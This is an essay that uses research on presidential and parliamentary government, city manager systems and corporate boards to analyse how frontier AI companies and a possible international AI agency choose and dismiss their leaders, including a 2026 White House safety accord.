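# What presidential and parliamentary government can teach the designers of frontier AI institutions

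## What separates presidential from parliamentary government, and where do AI institutions fit?

Presidential and parliamentary government are the two original forms of democratic constitution. In a presidential system, such as that of the United States, voters elect the chief executive separately from the legislature for a fixed term. In a parliamentary system, such as that of Britain or Germany, the chief executive stays in office only while the legislature tolerates them. Political scientists have argued for decades about which form lasts longer and which makes it easier to remove a bad leader.

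Their work bears on the few organisations that build frontier AI, the most capable general AI models of the day. At present, the people who run these organisations are mostly overseen by a company board, sometimes with a trust or foundation above it, and one day an international agency may oversee them. Whoever designs such a body has to decide how its head gets the job and can lose it, as the writers of national constitutions have had to do since 1787. Very little published work makes this comparison directly, so applying lessons from countries to AI institutions relies mostly on analogy, and each analogy needs checking.

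### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. They committed their companies to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, looking for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity and for models that break into other people's systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports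 from all of them and must make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

The accord is voluntary. Its two-page text creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. He also said, "It's almost like a constitution, in a way" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*).

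Görgen (2026) objected in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord hands the audits to the companies' own boards and that no public authority receives the reports. The first objection overstates the boards' role. An outside auditor does the assessing, and the board committee reads the results and follows them up, as Zuckerberg also explained in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The second objection is right. Under the accord the reports go no further than the board, whereas an accounting firm's audit opinion on a listed American company goes into a public filing, and regulators can inspect the firm's work.

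Much therefore depends on the fourth layer. The committee's task is to oversee, receive reports and see that problems get fixed, but the signatories gave it no power over the chief executive. If managers ignore the committee, its members can take the matter to the full board, which can replace the chief executive as a last resort. How credible that threat is depends on who appointed the directors and who can remove them, and the accord leaves each company's existing arrangements for both unchanged. It is also odd that executives were the ones who promised that boards would supervise them, as if a cabinet had promised that parliament would oversee it.

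The timetable is also least firm on this point. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates that the White House published in early December for the commitments. By 31 December each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and to "aim to hold" a meeting of the independent board committee. The meeting is the one item of the five that the companies have promised only to aim for. The timetable also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

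### Two questions: who chooses, and who can dismiss

Trump's comparison is useful if taken literally. For students of government, a constitution settles who chooses the executive and who can dismiss the executive before the term ends. Shugart and Carey (1992) use these two questions in *Presidents and Assemblies* to distinguish the two classic systems. In a parliamentary system, the elected assembly chooses the executive and may remove it. In a presidential system, voters choose the executive and the assembly through separate processes. Shugart and Carey describe those who act on behalf of others as agents. Parliamentary voters have one agent, the assembly, and the executive is the assembly's agent, while presidential voters have two agents, who may disagree.

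People tend to treat who chooses the executive and who can dismiss it as one question, because the answers go together in the best-known countries, but they don't have to. The framers of the US constitution considered letting Congress choose the executive and rejected the idea because they thought it would invite corruption. They never considered an executive whom Congress could dismiss at will. No such system yet existed; even the British cabinet still answered to the king. Parliament gained control of the cabinet over many decades, without anybody designing the arrangement. When the Latin American republics became independent, Shugart and Carey recount, several of them at first let the assembly choose the president, but for a fixed term, so the assembly had to wait until the term ended to replace him.

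Most governments fit one of four types. The first two rows of the table follow Shugart and Carey's definitions, and the other two cover mixed cases using the same questions.

| System | Who chooses the head of government? | Who can dismiss the head before the term ends? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | The assembly | The assembly, for any reason | Britain, Germany |
| Presidential | The voters | Nobody, short of impeachment | United States |
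| Semi-presidential | The voters choose a president, who usually picks the prime minister | The assembly can dismiss the prime minister; in some countries the president can too | France |
| Swiss collective executive | The assembly, which elects seven equal members | Nobody | Switzerland |

The parliamentary row leaves out a formality. The British monarch appoints the prime minister, but must choose whoever can command a majority in the House of Commons. The assembly can remove a government by a vote of no confidence simply because it has lost trust in it. Impeachment, in the second row, is much harder to use. It usually requires stated misconduct and a large majority. In the United States, it takes a majority of the House of Representatives to bring the charge and two thirds of the Senate to convict. The House has impeached three presidents, none of whom the Senate convicted.

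A semi-presidential system has both an elected president and a prime minister who answers to the legislature. Shugart and Carey divide these systems into two kinds according to who can dismiss the prime minister. Under premier-presidentialism, only the assembly can. France works this way: in December 2024 the National Assembly voted out Michel Barnier's government after about three months, while Emmanuel Macron, the president who had appointed him, stayed in office. Under president-parliamentarism, either the president or the assembly can dismiss the prime minister. Weimar Germany is the notorious example.

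Switzerland fits neither classic type. After each general election, the two chambers of its parliament jointly elect a Federal Council of seven people for four years. The seven govern together and take turns serving as president for a year, a title that gives no authority over the others. Parliament cannot vote a councillor out in mid-term. It can decline to re-elect one, as it did in 2007 with Christoph Blocher, the country's most prominent right-wing politician, but it very rarely does. The Swiss executive therefore depends on parliament for its seats, like a British cabinet, but serves a fixed term, like an American president.

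Two terms help in comparing these systems with organisations that are not states. Power is *fused* when the body that oversees the executive also chooses it and can dismiss it. Power is *separated* when the executive and its overseers come to office independently and cannot easily dismiss each other. Real cases range between the two. Shugart and Carey decline to treat presidential government as the polar opposite of parliamentary government, because some elected presidents have so little power that their countries are parliamentary in practice. They also report that most scholars at the time preferred the parliamentary form, partly under the influence of Juan Linz, while most new democracies kept choosing presidents. Linz blamed fixed terms and rival mandates for the collapse of presidential democracies.

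### How much power, and on whose sufferance

The two questions measure whether a leader depends on the overseers. They do not measure how much the leader can do in office, which is easy to confuse with dependence.

A British prime minister whose party holds a solid majority and votes as its whips direct has more power at home than most elected leaders, but can also lose the job faster. Such a prime minister can pass nearly any law, and no court can strike down an Act of Parliament. Boris Johnson won a majority of 80 in December 2019, but he was out of office by September 2022 because dozens of his ministers resigned and his own members of parliament no longer wanted him.

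A US president who faces a hostile Congress is in the opposite position on both counts, secure in office but often unable to do much. Congress can refuse the president's bills and budget requests, and the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, but Congress cannot remove the president without that two-thirds vote.

A head of government can also be both weak and easily removed, like the leader of a shaky coalition, or both strong and secure, like a president whose party controls both houses of Congress. The second combination should worry the designers of an AI institution most, because a mistaken or reckless head would have wide freedom to act and no one would be in a position to replace them.

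Three layers of the White House accord, namely monitoring, the internal team and the external auditor, produce information. They may make some decisions harder to take quietly, but they don't change the chief executive's hold on office. Only the board committee bears on whether the chief executive depends on another body to stay in office, and it does so only through the board it belongs to.

### The company with an ordinary board

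Shugart and Carey wrote about states, but their two questions are fairly easy to extend to a company because both have clear formal answers in company law.

Shareholders own the company and elect its directors, usually once a year, with one vote for each share. The directors form the governing board. They appoint the executive head, usually called the chief executive officer, set that person's pay, approve the largest decisions and are legally accountable for how they oversee the business. Separate committees do much of the detailed work on the accounts, pay and finding new directors. Directors who have no job or significant business with the company count as independent, and American stock exchanges require listed companies to fill the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, with independent directors. The committee in the accord follows this model but oversees AI safety instead of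 the accounts.

On paper, an ordinary company is parliamentary. The board hires the chief executive and can fire them at any meeting by a simple majority, without proving misconduct, much as a parliament can remove a prime minister through a vote of no confidence. A contract may entitle the departing executive to a large payment, but it rarely gives a right to stay. The chief executive also tends to sit on the board, as a British prime minister sits in the House of Commons, whereas an American president may not sit in Congress.

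In practice, the current board normally nominates the candidates for the next one, and shareholders mostly approve them unopposed. Directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they are judging. In some companies the chief executive also chairs the board. Huang has great personal authority at Nvidia, which he co-founded and has led since 1993. He owns only a few percent of its shares, each with a single vote, so the board could dismiss him at any time. Few people expect it to, and in this he resembles a prime minister with a disciplined majority.

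Meta is a harder case, and it shows that the two questions sometimes have to be asked about the directors as well as the chief executive. Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive. He also owns supervoting shares, which carry ten votes each, far more than their economic value would give them, and these give him a majority of all the votes at the company. The board can formally dismiss him, but he can replace the directors, so its power over him is limited. A prime minister cannot elect most of parliament alone, and a parliament chosen that way would not be much of a check.

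At Google, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of its parent company, hold roughly half the votes through supervoting shares. Pichai, who signed the accord, is an employee without any such block, so he really does depend on the board and, behind it, on two people who hold no executive title. When these companies each set up an independent committee to satisfy the accord, the committees may look alike on an organisation chart, but their members will deal with chief executives whose job security differs greatly.

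### The company with a trust or foundation above the board

Two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have added another layer of governance. Both are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects a majority of Anthropic's.

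This arrangement is older than AI. Foundations control several large Danish companies, the best known of which is the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, where the foundation holds about three quarters of the votes. In 2025, seven Novo Nordisk directors, including the chair, left after a dispute with the foundation over how quickly to renew the board, and the foundation did not need to argue that they had done anything wrong.

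The board still oversees the business and hires and fires the chief executive. The trust or foundation guards a written purpose, such as a benefit to the public or to patients, mainly by choosing directors. It does not ordinarily run anything. For the chief executive, the arrangement remains parliamentary, with the board in the place of the assembly. But trustees with a mission elect the directors, instead of investors with a financial stake as in an ordinary company.

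This protects directors who put the purpose ahead of profit, since the investors cannot vote them out for it. But it leaves the question of who holds the trustees accountable. When trustees choose their own successors, as they often do, the chain of who can dismiss whom ends with a few people whom nobody outside the group has chosen. Unlike a parliament, they never have to face voters, so the quality of the whole structure depends on who they are and how much they know.

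A trust's control over the board depends on the details of its powers. A body that can remove directors at any time has much more control than one that can only fill vacancies. If the trust fills some seats and shareholders fill others, the chief executive faces a board whose members owe their places to different people. If founders also hold supervoting shares, the trust and the founders may each have a sound claim to the final say. A trust could instead have the power to block particular acts, such as the release of a model, without any say over who runs the company. That would bring it closer to the American system, where Congress can reject a president's bill but must still work with the president.

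### The intergovernmental body

An organisation whose members are states normally has three main parts. An assembly of all member states, usually with one vote each, meets every year or two to approve the budget and general direction. A smaller board or council of member states meets more often to supervise the work. A director-general, or an executive head with a similar title, runs the permanent staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for many proposals for an AI agency, has a General Conference of all members, a 35-member Board of Governors and a Director General.

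Shugart and Carey observe that assemblies are parochial by design, because they exist to speak for particular places and interests, while the executive has to think about the whole. The contrast is extreme in an international body, where delegates speak on instructions from their governments. The director-general is often the only person in the room whose job is to consider the organisation's purpose rather than one country's position.

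The member states choose the head of such a body, much as a parliament chooses a prime minister, but the head serves a fixed term. At the atomic agency, the Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference. The agency's statute puts the Director General under the Board's control but contains no procedure for dismissal. The closest matches in the table are the Swiss Federal Council and those early Latin American presidents whom an assembly chose but could not remove before their terms expired. As in Switzerland, the possibility of another term gives those who choose the head some influence during the current one.

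The likeness is limited, because a Swiss councillor governs a country, while a director-general has a staff, a budget that others control and whatever authority the treaty grants. Most heads of international bodies are fairly secure but not very powerful, so of the leaders compared here they most resemble the president facing a hostile Congress. If an AI agency had the right to halt a training run, or had powerful models of its own, security in office would protect someone with much more power.

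Some AI institutions are still too unfinished to classify. According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July 2026 to set up an industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which might open by early 2027 and would define how companies report incidents. Trump has also floated a committee of ten to oversee the industry, but has not specified its members, powers or start date. If the companies alone fill the standards body's governing board, its director will be like a prime minister whose parliament consists entirely of the firms the body supervises, and those firms will be able to dismiss the director for being too strict.

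## Do parliamentary democracies really last longer?

Juan Linz, a political scientist at Yale, made the best-known case against presidential government in a short 1990 essay, *The Perils of Presidentialism*. Much of Latin America had recently come out of military rule, and Eastern Europe was starting to write new constitutions. Linz pointed out that most of the world's stable democracies were parliamentary, and that the United States was the only presidential democracy with a long unbroken history. He thought this pattern was largely due to the design of presidential government.

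### What Linz claimed

Linz made four claims, offered as tendencies rather than laws. The most fundamental is about dual legitimacy, where two authorities each have a valid claim to decide and neither ranks above the other. When an elected president and an elected legislature disagree, both can truthfully say that the people chose them, and no democratic principle settles which should give way. Linz noted that the army had often stepped into such disputes as a self-appointed referee.

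Fixed terms make this worse because opponents who cannot wait for the term to end, and who lack the votes for impeachment, may turn to illegal means. In a parliamentary system, a crisis of government need not become a constitutional crisis.

Linz also thought that presidential elections were too risky, because one candidate wins the entire executive, however narrowly, and the others get nothing until the next election. Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 with 36 percent of the vote and a six-year term, and a military coup overthrew him in 1973. In most parliaments, a party with 36 percent would have needed partners to govern. Linz called presidentialism "ineluctably problematic" because of this winner-take-all rule. In *The Virtues of Parliamentarism* (1990), a reply to the political scientist Donald Horowitz, he conceded that a single party with a parliamentary majority comes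 close to taking everything too.

Linz's remaining claim was about political style. A president is both head of state and a party leader, with a personal mandate from the whole nation. Linz expected presidents to mistake their own supporters for "the people" and to treat opposition as obstruction. A prime minister has to sit among the opposition, answer its questions and keep colleagues content from week to week, which teaches different habits.

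### The gap in the raw numbers

In an early count in 1993, Scott Mainwaring, a specialist in Latin American politics, found 31 countries that had been democracies for at least 25 years without a break. Twenty-four were parliamentary and only four were presidential: the United States, Costa Rica, Colombia and Venezuela. He blamed the small number of presidential democracies on the combination of a president with a legislature of many parties. When there are two big parties, the president's party often has a majority or close to it, but when there are five, the president almost always needs allies. Those allies can leave without bringing the government down, so they have little reason to stay when it becomes unpopular. Chile was the only presidential democracy with many parties he found that had ever lasted 25 years.

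A list of surviving democracies leaves out how many countries tried each system. Four long-lived presidential democracies would be a good record if the world had only ever had five. Later researchers therefore divided the number of breakdowns by the total number of years that countries had spent as democracies. This gives a yearly risk of breakdown. Dividing one by that risk gives an expected lifetime, so a risk of 1.71 percent a year means about 58 years.

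Przeworski, Alvarez and colleagues (1996), in *What Makes Democracies Endure?*, applied this approach to 135 countries from 1950 to 1990, among which they found 50 parliamentary and 46 presidential democracies. They estimated the expected life of a presidential democracy at roughly 20 years and that of a parliamentary one at a little over 70. Two members of that team, Cheibub and Limongi (2002), repeated the exercise for a longer period in *Democratic Institutions and Regime Survival*. They reported that one in every 23 presidential regimes died each year, against one in 58 parliamentary ones. Cheibub (2007) extended the data to 2002 in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy*, and Adserà and Boix (2006) went back to the middle of the nineteenth century in *Constitutions and Democratic Breakdowns*.

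| Study | Period | Yearly risk, presidential | Yearly risk, parliamentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheibub and Limongi | 1946–1999 | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Cheibub | 1946–2002 | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Adserà and Boix | Mid-19th century to 1999 | 2.9% | 1.3% |

At Cheibub's rates, a new parliamentary democracy has about a 65 percent chance of lasting 25 years and a presidential one about 35 percent. Nobody in this debate disputes that gap. But the first two rows use largely the same data, so they count as one piece of evidence. Adserà and Boix used a separate classification that groups semi-presidential systems with presidential ones, so the Nazi takeover of 1933 counts as a failure of presidential government. *Constitutional Frameworks and Democratic Consolidation* (Stepan and Skach, 1993) had already found, from several other sources, that stable democracy was much more strongly associated with pure parliamentary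 government than with pure presidential government.

### Is the presidency the cause?

Income explains only part of why parliamentary democracies last longer. They tend to be richer than presidential ones, and rich democracies of any kind rarely die. In very poor countries, at about the income level of sub-Saharan Africa, Cheibub and Limongi report that one democracy in eight dies each year under either system. Above that level, parliamentary democracies do consistently better. They are at least as likely to survive an economic crisis as presidential democracies are to survive a boom.

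At the top of the scale the difference disappears again. Adserà and Boix found that above an income of $8,000 a head, in 1996 dollars, no democracy of either type had collapsed, except Argentina's in 1976. They found a similar pattern with land. Where family farms held less than a quarter of the farmland, presidential democracies were about twice as unstable as parliamentary ones, and where land was spread fairly evenly the gap closed. They explain this by what a president can seize. Mines and plantations cannot leave the country, so a president whom the legislature cannot easily dismiss may grab them to enrich and entrench himself, until either democracy withers or the army steps in. Where wealth can move abroad, the temptation is smaller. Overall they judge that the constitution has a moderate to small effect on whether democracy lasts, with presidencies in developing countries as one of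 two exceptions. (The other is federalism, which helps.)

If Linz and Mainwaring were right about how presidential democracies fail, breakdowns should be more common when a president faces a hostile or fragmented legislature. Cheibub and Limongi tested this on data for 1946 to 1996. In years when the parties' seats and the veto rules made deadlock likely, one presidential democracy in 26 broke down, compared with one in 31 in other years, a small difference. The yearly risk was higher when the president's own party lacked a majority, at 4.6 percent compared with 2.9 percent otherwise. Cheibub and Limongi dismiss this gap because it almost disappears once the seats of the president's coalition partners are included. That suggests presidents can often build the alliances that Linz expected them to lack.

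The number of parties showed no clear pattern either. The measure used here, the effective number of parties, weights each party by its size, so tiny ones hardly count. The yearly risk of breakdown was highest, at 7.1 percent, with between three and four effective parties, which fits Mainwaring's argument, and lowest, at 1.1 percent, with more than five. The low risk above five parties does not fit the argument, but it reflects a single breakdown in about 90 years of government, so it is weak evidence on its own.

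Cheibub explains the gap differently, arguing that presidential democracies fail sooner because of where they are. He is describing selection bias, which arises when whatever sorts cases into groups also affects the outcome. Spanish America adopted presidents when it became independent in the nineteenth century and mostly kept them, and in the twentieth century its armies repeatedly seized power. A democracy that follows a military dictatorship inherits officers who have weapons, an organisation and experience of ruling, and they may well seize power again. So the presidential group contains many countries where any democracy would have been in danger. If we compare the two groups without allowing for this, we attribute to presidential government failures that the military caused.

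Cheibub tested the idea with a regression on 2,446 country-years, which estimates how much each factor adds to the risk of breakdown when the others are held constant. Terry's *Measuring the Presidential Risk Factor* (2008) reproduces the results. When the regression controls only for income, a presidential system raises the risk, with a coefficient of 0.284. When Cheibub adds military legacy, meaning that soldiers directly or indirectly ran the last dictatorship, the presidential coefficient falls to 0.059, which is not significantly different from zero. The coefficient on military legacy is 0.539 and highly significant. Adding a separate factor for Latin America changes almost nothing, so the region itself does not account for the higher risk.

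These coefficients are hard to read on their own. For a country with an income of $3,000 a head, they work out to the following yearly risks of breakdown:

| | Parliamentary | Presidential |
|---|---|---|
| Military legacy left out of the analysis | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| No military legacy | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Military legacy | 4.1% | 4.7% |

A presidency doubles the risk of democratic breakdown in the table's first row and adds very little in the other two. In those rows, the risk depends on whether the army used to rule.

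This is a strong reply to Linz, but it does not settle the question. The estimate of 0.059 has a p-value of 0.69, which implies a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.29 either way. The data are therefore consistent with a presidential effect of zero and with one as large as the 0.284 that Cheibub started with. He claims that presidential institutions do not cause instability, but he has shown only that the harm is unproven.

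Chile was a presidential democracy when the army took over in 1973, so the democracy that returned in 1990 had a military legacy. If Linz was right that the presidency contributed to the coup, it also helped to produce the legacy that Cheibub uses to explain the later risk of democratic breakdown. Taking that legacy into account would then hide part of the presidency's effect. A fair test would have to establish why the army became strong, which is harder to measure.

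Other studies have reached different results. Five years earlier, Cheibub and Limongi had acknowledged that presidential democracies were more likely to follow military rule, but said that they still collapsed sooner than parliamentary ones with the same kind of past. Their evidence came from a book they had written with Przeworski and Alvarez, which covered 1950 to 1990 and so missed the many new democracies of the 1990s. Milan Svolik, in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008), separated democracies that had become secure from those still at risk. He found that the type of executive affected whether a democracy became secure, even after allowing for its authoritarian past, which also had an effect.

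Parliamentary democracies do last longer, even after accounting for income, region and country size. Accounting for a military past may remove most of the gap, depending on the sample and method. Linz's idea that deadlock between president and legislature kills democracies has fared worst. Anyone who recommends a parliamentary design for an AI agency because parliamentary democracies last more than twice as long is relying on the unadjusted figure.

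The record since these data end is more favorable to presidential government. Argentina has been a democracy since 1983, Brazil and Uruguay since 1985 and Chile since 1990. All four are presidential and followed military dictatorships, and Brazil has one of the most fragmented legislatures in the world, so Linz, Mainwaring and Cheibub would each have had reason to worry about them. But these countries have also become much richer, so their survival fits Adserà and Boix's finding about income better than it fits any theory about constitutions.

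### Do parliamentary countries govern better?

A system might last no longer than another and still produce better government. In *Are Parliamentary Systems Better?* (2009), John Gerring, Strom Thacker and Carola Moreno compared countries' accumulated experience of parliamentary rule with 14 indicators of political, economic and human development. More parliamentary experience was associated with better results, clearly in economic and human development but less clearly in politics.

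Counting a country's years of parliamentary rule has a drawback. A country accumulates those years only if its democracy survives, and democracies tend to survive in rich, peaceful countries. Wealth and peace may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of parliamentary government.

Richard McManus and Gulcin Ozkan estimated the economic effect in *Who Does Better for the Economy?* (2018), using data on 119 countries from 1950 to 2015. Under presidents, output grew 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly, inflation was at least four points higher, and incomes were more unequal. Over 30 years, the difference in growth would make a parliamentary country's economy 20 to 43 percent bigger than that of a presidential country that started level with it. That is a large difference to attribute to how a country chooses its head of government.

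Few countries switch from one system to the other, so an estimate like this depends mostly on comparing different countries, which raises the selection problem again. Latin America has most of the long-standing presidencies and also had the debt crisis and runaway inflation of the 1980s. Presidents may have made those worse, for instance by spending heavily before elections that they faced alone, but the averages cannot separate that effect from those of copper prices or the cost of foreign loans. Both studies point the same way as the survival figures, but like those figures, they may reflect other differences between the countries.

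### The United States as the exception

Linz had to explain why the United States, the oldest presidential democracy, was also one of the most stable democracies in the world. He credited its loose, moderate parties. Members of Congress voted across party lines, so a president without a majority could usually win votes from the other party. He warned that in polarised countries with disciplined parties, the same constitution would produce conflict.

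American parties are now disciplined and far apart, and several writers have applied Linz's explanation to the United States itself. Charles Lane wrote in the Washington Post, 26 years after Linz's essay, that it had anticipated the country's troubles with "eerie explanatory power", according to Democracy Digest's *Is presidentialist democracy failing?* Mark Satta, a philosopher at Wayne State University, argues in Justice Everywhere's *The United States’ Perils of Presidentialism* that the country has become the kind of society Linz thought vulnerable. On 6 January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying that the sitting president had lost, which is close to what Linz feared would happen when an election leaves the losers with nothing.

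Wealth, rather than the parties Linz points to, may explain why American democracy has survived. The country's income is many times the level above which Adserà and Boix found almost no breakdowns. But it was below that level until well into the twentieth century, and its constitution survived those years too, despite a civil war. One country cannot show which explanation is right, and the historical data include almost no very rich, polarised presidential democracies.

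The data also capture gradual decline poorly, which matters more now than it did in 1990. They count a democracy as ended when it becomes a dictatorship, and they use a minimal test of democracy, roughly whether the opposition can still win an election. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) described how open coups had become rarer while elected leaders increasingly weakened courts, the press and electoral rules step by step. A country's leaders can weaken these institutions a great deal before the data count a breakdown.

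Parliamentary government does not obviously protect against this. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in 2010 with just over half the vote, and wrote a new constitution without the opposition's support. Parliament could have dismissed him at any time, but his own party controlled it and did not want to. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan curbed the press and the courts during his 11 years as prime minister. He then became president, and in 2017 he won a referendum to abolish the prime minister's office. A study that sorted countries by their present constitution would attribute Turkey's decline to presidential government, although much of it happened under a parliamentary one.

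## Can evidence about countries be applied to companies and international agencies?

Researchers who compare countries have few cases, and those cases differ in wealth, history and the behaviour of their armies. Comparing American cities avoids much of this problem, because there are thousands of them, they share one national legal system, and none has an army. Most use one of two forms of government, which resemble the presidential and parliamentary systems. Cities are also closer in scale to an AI company than countries are.

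### Elected mayors and hired managers

*Government Form and Public Spending* (Coate and Knight, 2009) likens the mayor-council form of city government to presidential government and the council-manager form to parliamentary government. Under the mayor-council form, voters elect a mayor and a council separately, and the two make policy together. Under the council-manager form, voters elect a council, which makes policy and hires a professional manager to run the administration. The council can vote to replace the manager at any time. Staunton, Virginia, adopted the council-manager form in 1908, and reformers spread it as a cure for corrupt and quarrelsome city politics.

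A city manager is only partly like a prime minister, because a prime minister leads policy and a city manager formally has no authority over it. The chief executive of an AI company also sets strategy, so the evidence on city managers applies best to the administrative side of that job.

Coate and Knight expected mayor-council cities to spend less, because a new programme there needs the support of both the mayor and a majority of the council. They matched surveys of cities with more than 2,500 residents to census figures on city finances. After adjusting for state, population, income, education and age, they found that mayor-council cities spent 8 to 16 percent less per resident, or roughly $80 to $160 a year. They also followed cities that changed their form of government and estimated that an elected mayor lowered spending by about 9 percent.

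The second estimate depends on 71 switches to a manager and 32 to a mayor. The economist Lynn MacDonald found no difference in spending in an earlier analysis of very similar data. MacDonald identified switches by comparing a city's answers in successive surveys. Coate and Knight found more than 200 cities that appeared to switch and then switch back five years later, and they suspected that officials had confused the labels. Errors like that would hide a real effect. But Coate and Knight's cross-sectional result weakened when they left out cities with fewer than 10,000 people, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

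Lower spending does not prove that a city is better governed, because in Coate and Knight's model the mayor's extra veto blocks some programmes that most voters want as well as some that they dislike. The lower spending also depends on what happens when the mayor and council disagree. If a programme went ahead unless both opposed it, mayor-council cities would spend more. Similarly, an AI company would probably release fewer models if its board and its trust both had to approve each release, and more if both had to object to stop one.

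The evidence on corruption favours managers more clearly. *Ethics by Design*, a 2019 article by Kimberly Nelson and Whitney Afonso of the University of North Carolina, found that council-manager cities were 57 percent less likely to have corruption convictions than mayor-council cities. Newfarmer publicised the figure through the city managers' professional association, which has an interest in it, but a second analysis also found a lower risk of corruption under managers. *Hot town, corruption in the city* used propensity scores to compare cities that were about equally likely to have a manager, judging by characteristics such as population and poverty.

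That method accounts only for characteristics that researchers can measure. A city whose residents care a lot about honest government might both hire a manager and elect honest councillors. Convictions also depend on how hard prosecutors look.

On other kinds of performance, the differences are smaller. *Social Science Research on Different Forms of Local Governance* (Pruitt, Artis and Block, 2023) reviewed the research for a commission reconsidering the city charter of Richmond, Virginia. It reports that cities run by managers have sounder finances, but in one study the gap in budget solvency between the two extremes was only $4 million to $5 million. At least four studies linked managers to more innovation, but more found no significant difference. The largest and most consistent difference was in voter turnout, which was higher in cities run by mayors.

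It is hard to say whether professional managers manage better. Carr (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Performance of Council‐Manager Government?*, examined the evidence for ten claims in their favour and concluded that the claim of better management had "yet to be seriously engaged".

Tiago Ribeiro dos Santos, a Brazilian diplomat, draws a much stronger conclusion in *Why Not Parliamentarism?* (2020). He argues that countries, companies and cities all do better under parliamentary arrangements, and that council-manager cities did better or no differently on every objective measure studied. The turnout evidence contradicts that claim. In *Yay Parliaments*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson found the evidence on cities the most persuasive part of the book, partly because one study had 12,238 observations. But the result he quotes from that study, a 9 percent difference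 in spending, depends on about 100 switches in form of government, and it shows that manager cities spend more. Santos's evidence holds up for corruption and, more modestly, for financial soundness.

### Chairs, chief executives and staggered boards

Santos also observes that modern companies all follow something like the parliamentary model. Before 1850, unincorporated companies could choose almost any arrangement they liked, and many experimented. He takes the survival of the parliamentary form as evidence that it works.

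A board probably works for investors, who choose where to put their money, but that is little evidence of how well it protects people outside the company. Modern company law also makes a board the standard arrangement, so founders no longer design a structure from scratch. Companies with boards still differ in ways that researchers can compare.

Companies differ in whether the chief executive also chairs the board, an arrangement researchers call CEO duality. A chief executive who does both, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, is like a prime minister who also presides over parliament and sets its agenda. FCLTGlobal's *CEO Tenure is More Important than the CEO-Chair Debate* (2026) reports that 46 percent of large listed American companies combine the roles.

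Combining the roles of chief executive and board chair has no consistent effect on financial performance. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Dan Dalton and colleagues pooled the results of 31 studies of board leadership and found almost no relationship between the two. Yu, in *CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, later reviewed 314 studies and traced their conflicting results to differences in samples, measures and methods. Akorede and Zakharova (2025), in *Does CEO duality matter when it comes to innovation?*, found similarly mixed results for innovation.

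Selection bias is a problem here too, as it was in the comparison of presidents and prime ministers. A board may reward a successful chief executive by making them chair as well, and a board in trouble may separate the roles to calm its investors. A simple comparison would then make duality look like the cause of success that came before it. Even when the average is near zero, duality may have helped some companies and harmed others.

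FCLTGlobal found that chief executives who also chair the board tend to stay longer. If this is because their boards are less willing to dismiss them, it may matter more for an AI company than the lack of an effect on profit. Cause and effect are unclear here too, because long-serving executives may be more likely to be made chair.

Boards also differ in how quickly shareholders can replace them. On a staggered board, directors usually serve three-year terms and a third face election each year, so an investor with a majority of the votes normally needs two annual meetings to replace most of the board. Anthropic plans to have a staggered board.

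Staggering directors' terms delays a change of control. Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian examined hostile takeover bids between 1996 and 2000 and reported in 2002 that an effective staggered board raised the average target company's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether staggered boards are good for companies. In 2005 Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that companies with staggered boards had lower market values. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe followed companies over time and reported in 2017 that adopting a staggered board did not reduce value, and that value rose at companies engaged in innovation. They argued that directors whose seats are secure can commit to long projects. *In Search of Good Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a field that still has no consensus on whether boards should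 be more accountable to shareholders or better insulated from them.

Nearly all of this research measures returns to shareholders. An AI company could earn excellent returns while imposing serious risks on the public, and it would be well governed by that measure. The studies provide some evidence on who keeps control, but almost none on safety.

### Should companies copy governments?

The economists Benz and Frey (2007) argue in *Corporate governance* that companies can learn from how democracies restrain politicians. They wrote after a series of corporate scandals and made proposals about executives' pay, the division of power within the firm, succession at the top and competition for important positions.

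Their companion article, *Can Private Learn from Public Governance?* (Frey and Benz, 2005), recommends paying fixed incomes and carefully selecting staff who already care about the organisation's goals. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Taking Cues From the Public Sector* sums up the other ideas as checks and balances, competitive elections and term limits. Conner (2007) extends the advice to nonprofits, which include the foundation above OpenAI's board.

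Some of these proposals would change AI companies a great deal. A ten-year term limit would have removed Huang as head of Nvidia in 2003. Contested elections would give shareholders a choice of directors, though at Meta Zuckerberg would still decide the result. Fixed pay might weaken the temptation to rush out a product, but it would have little effect on founders, whose wealth comes mostly from shares they already own.

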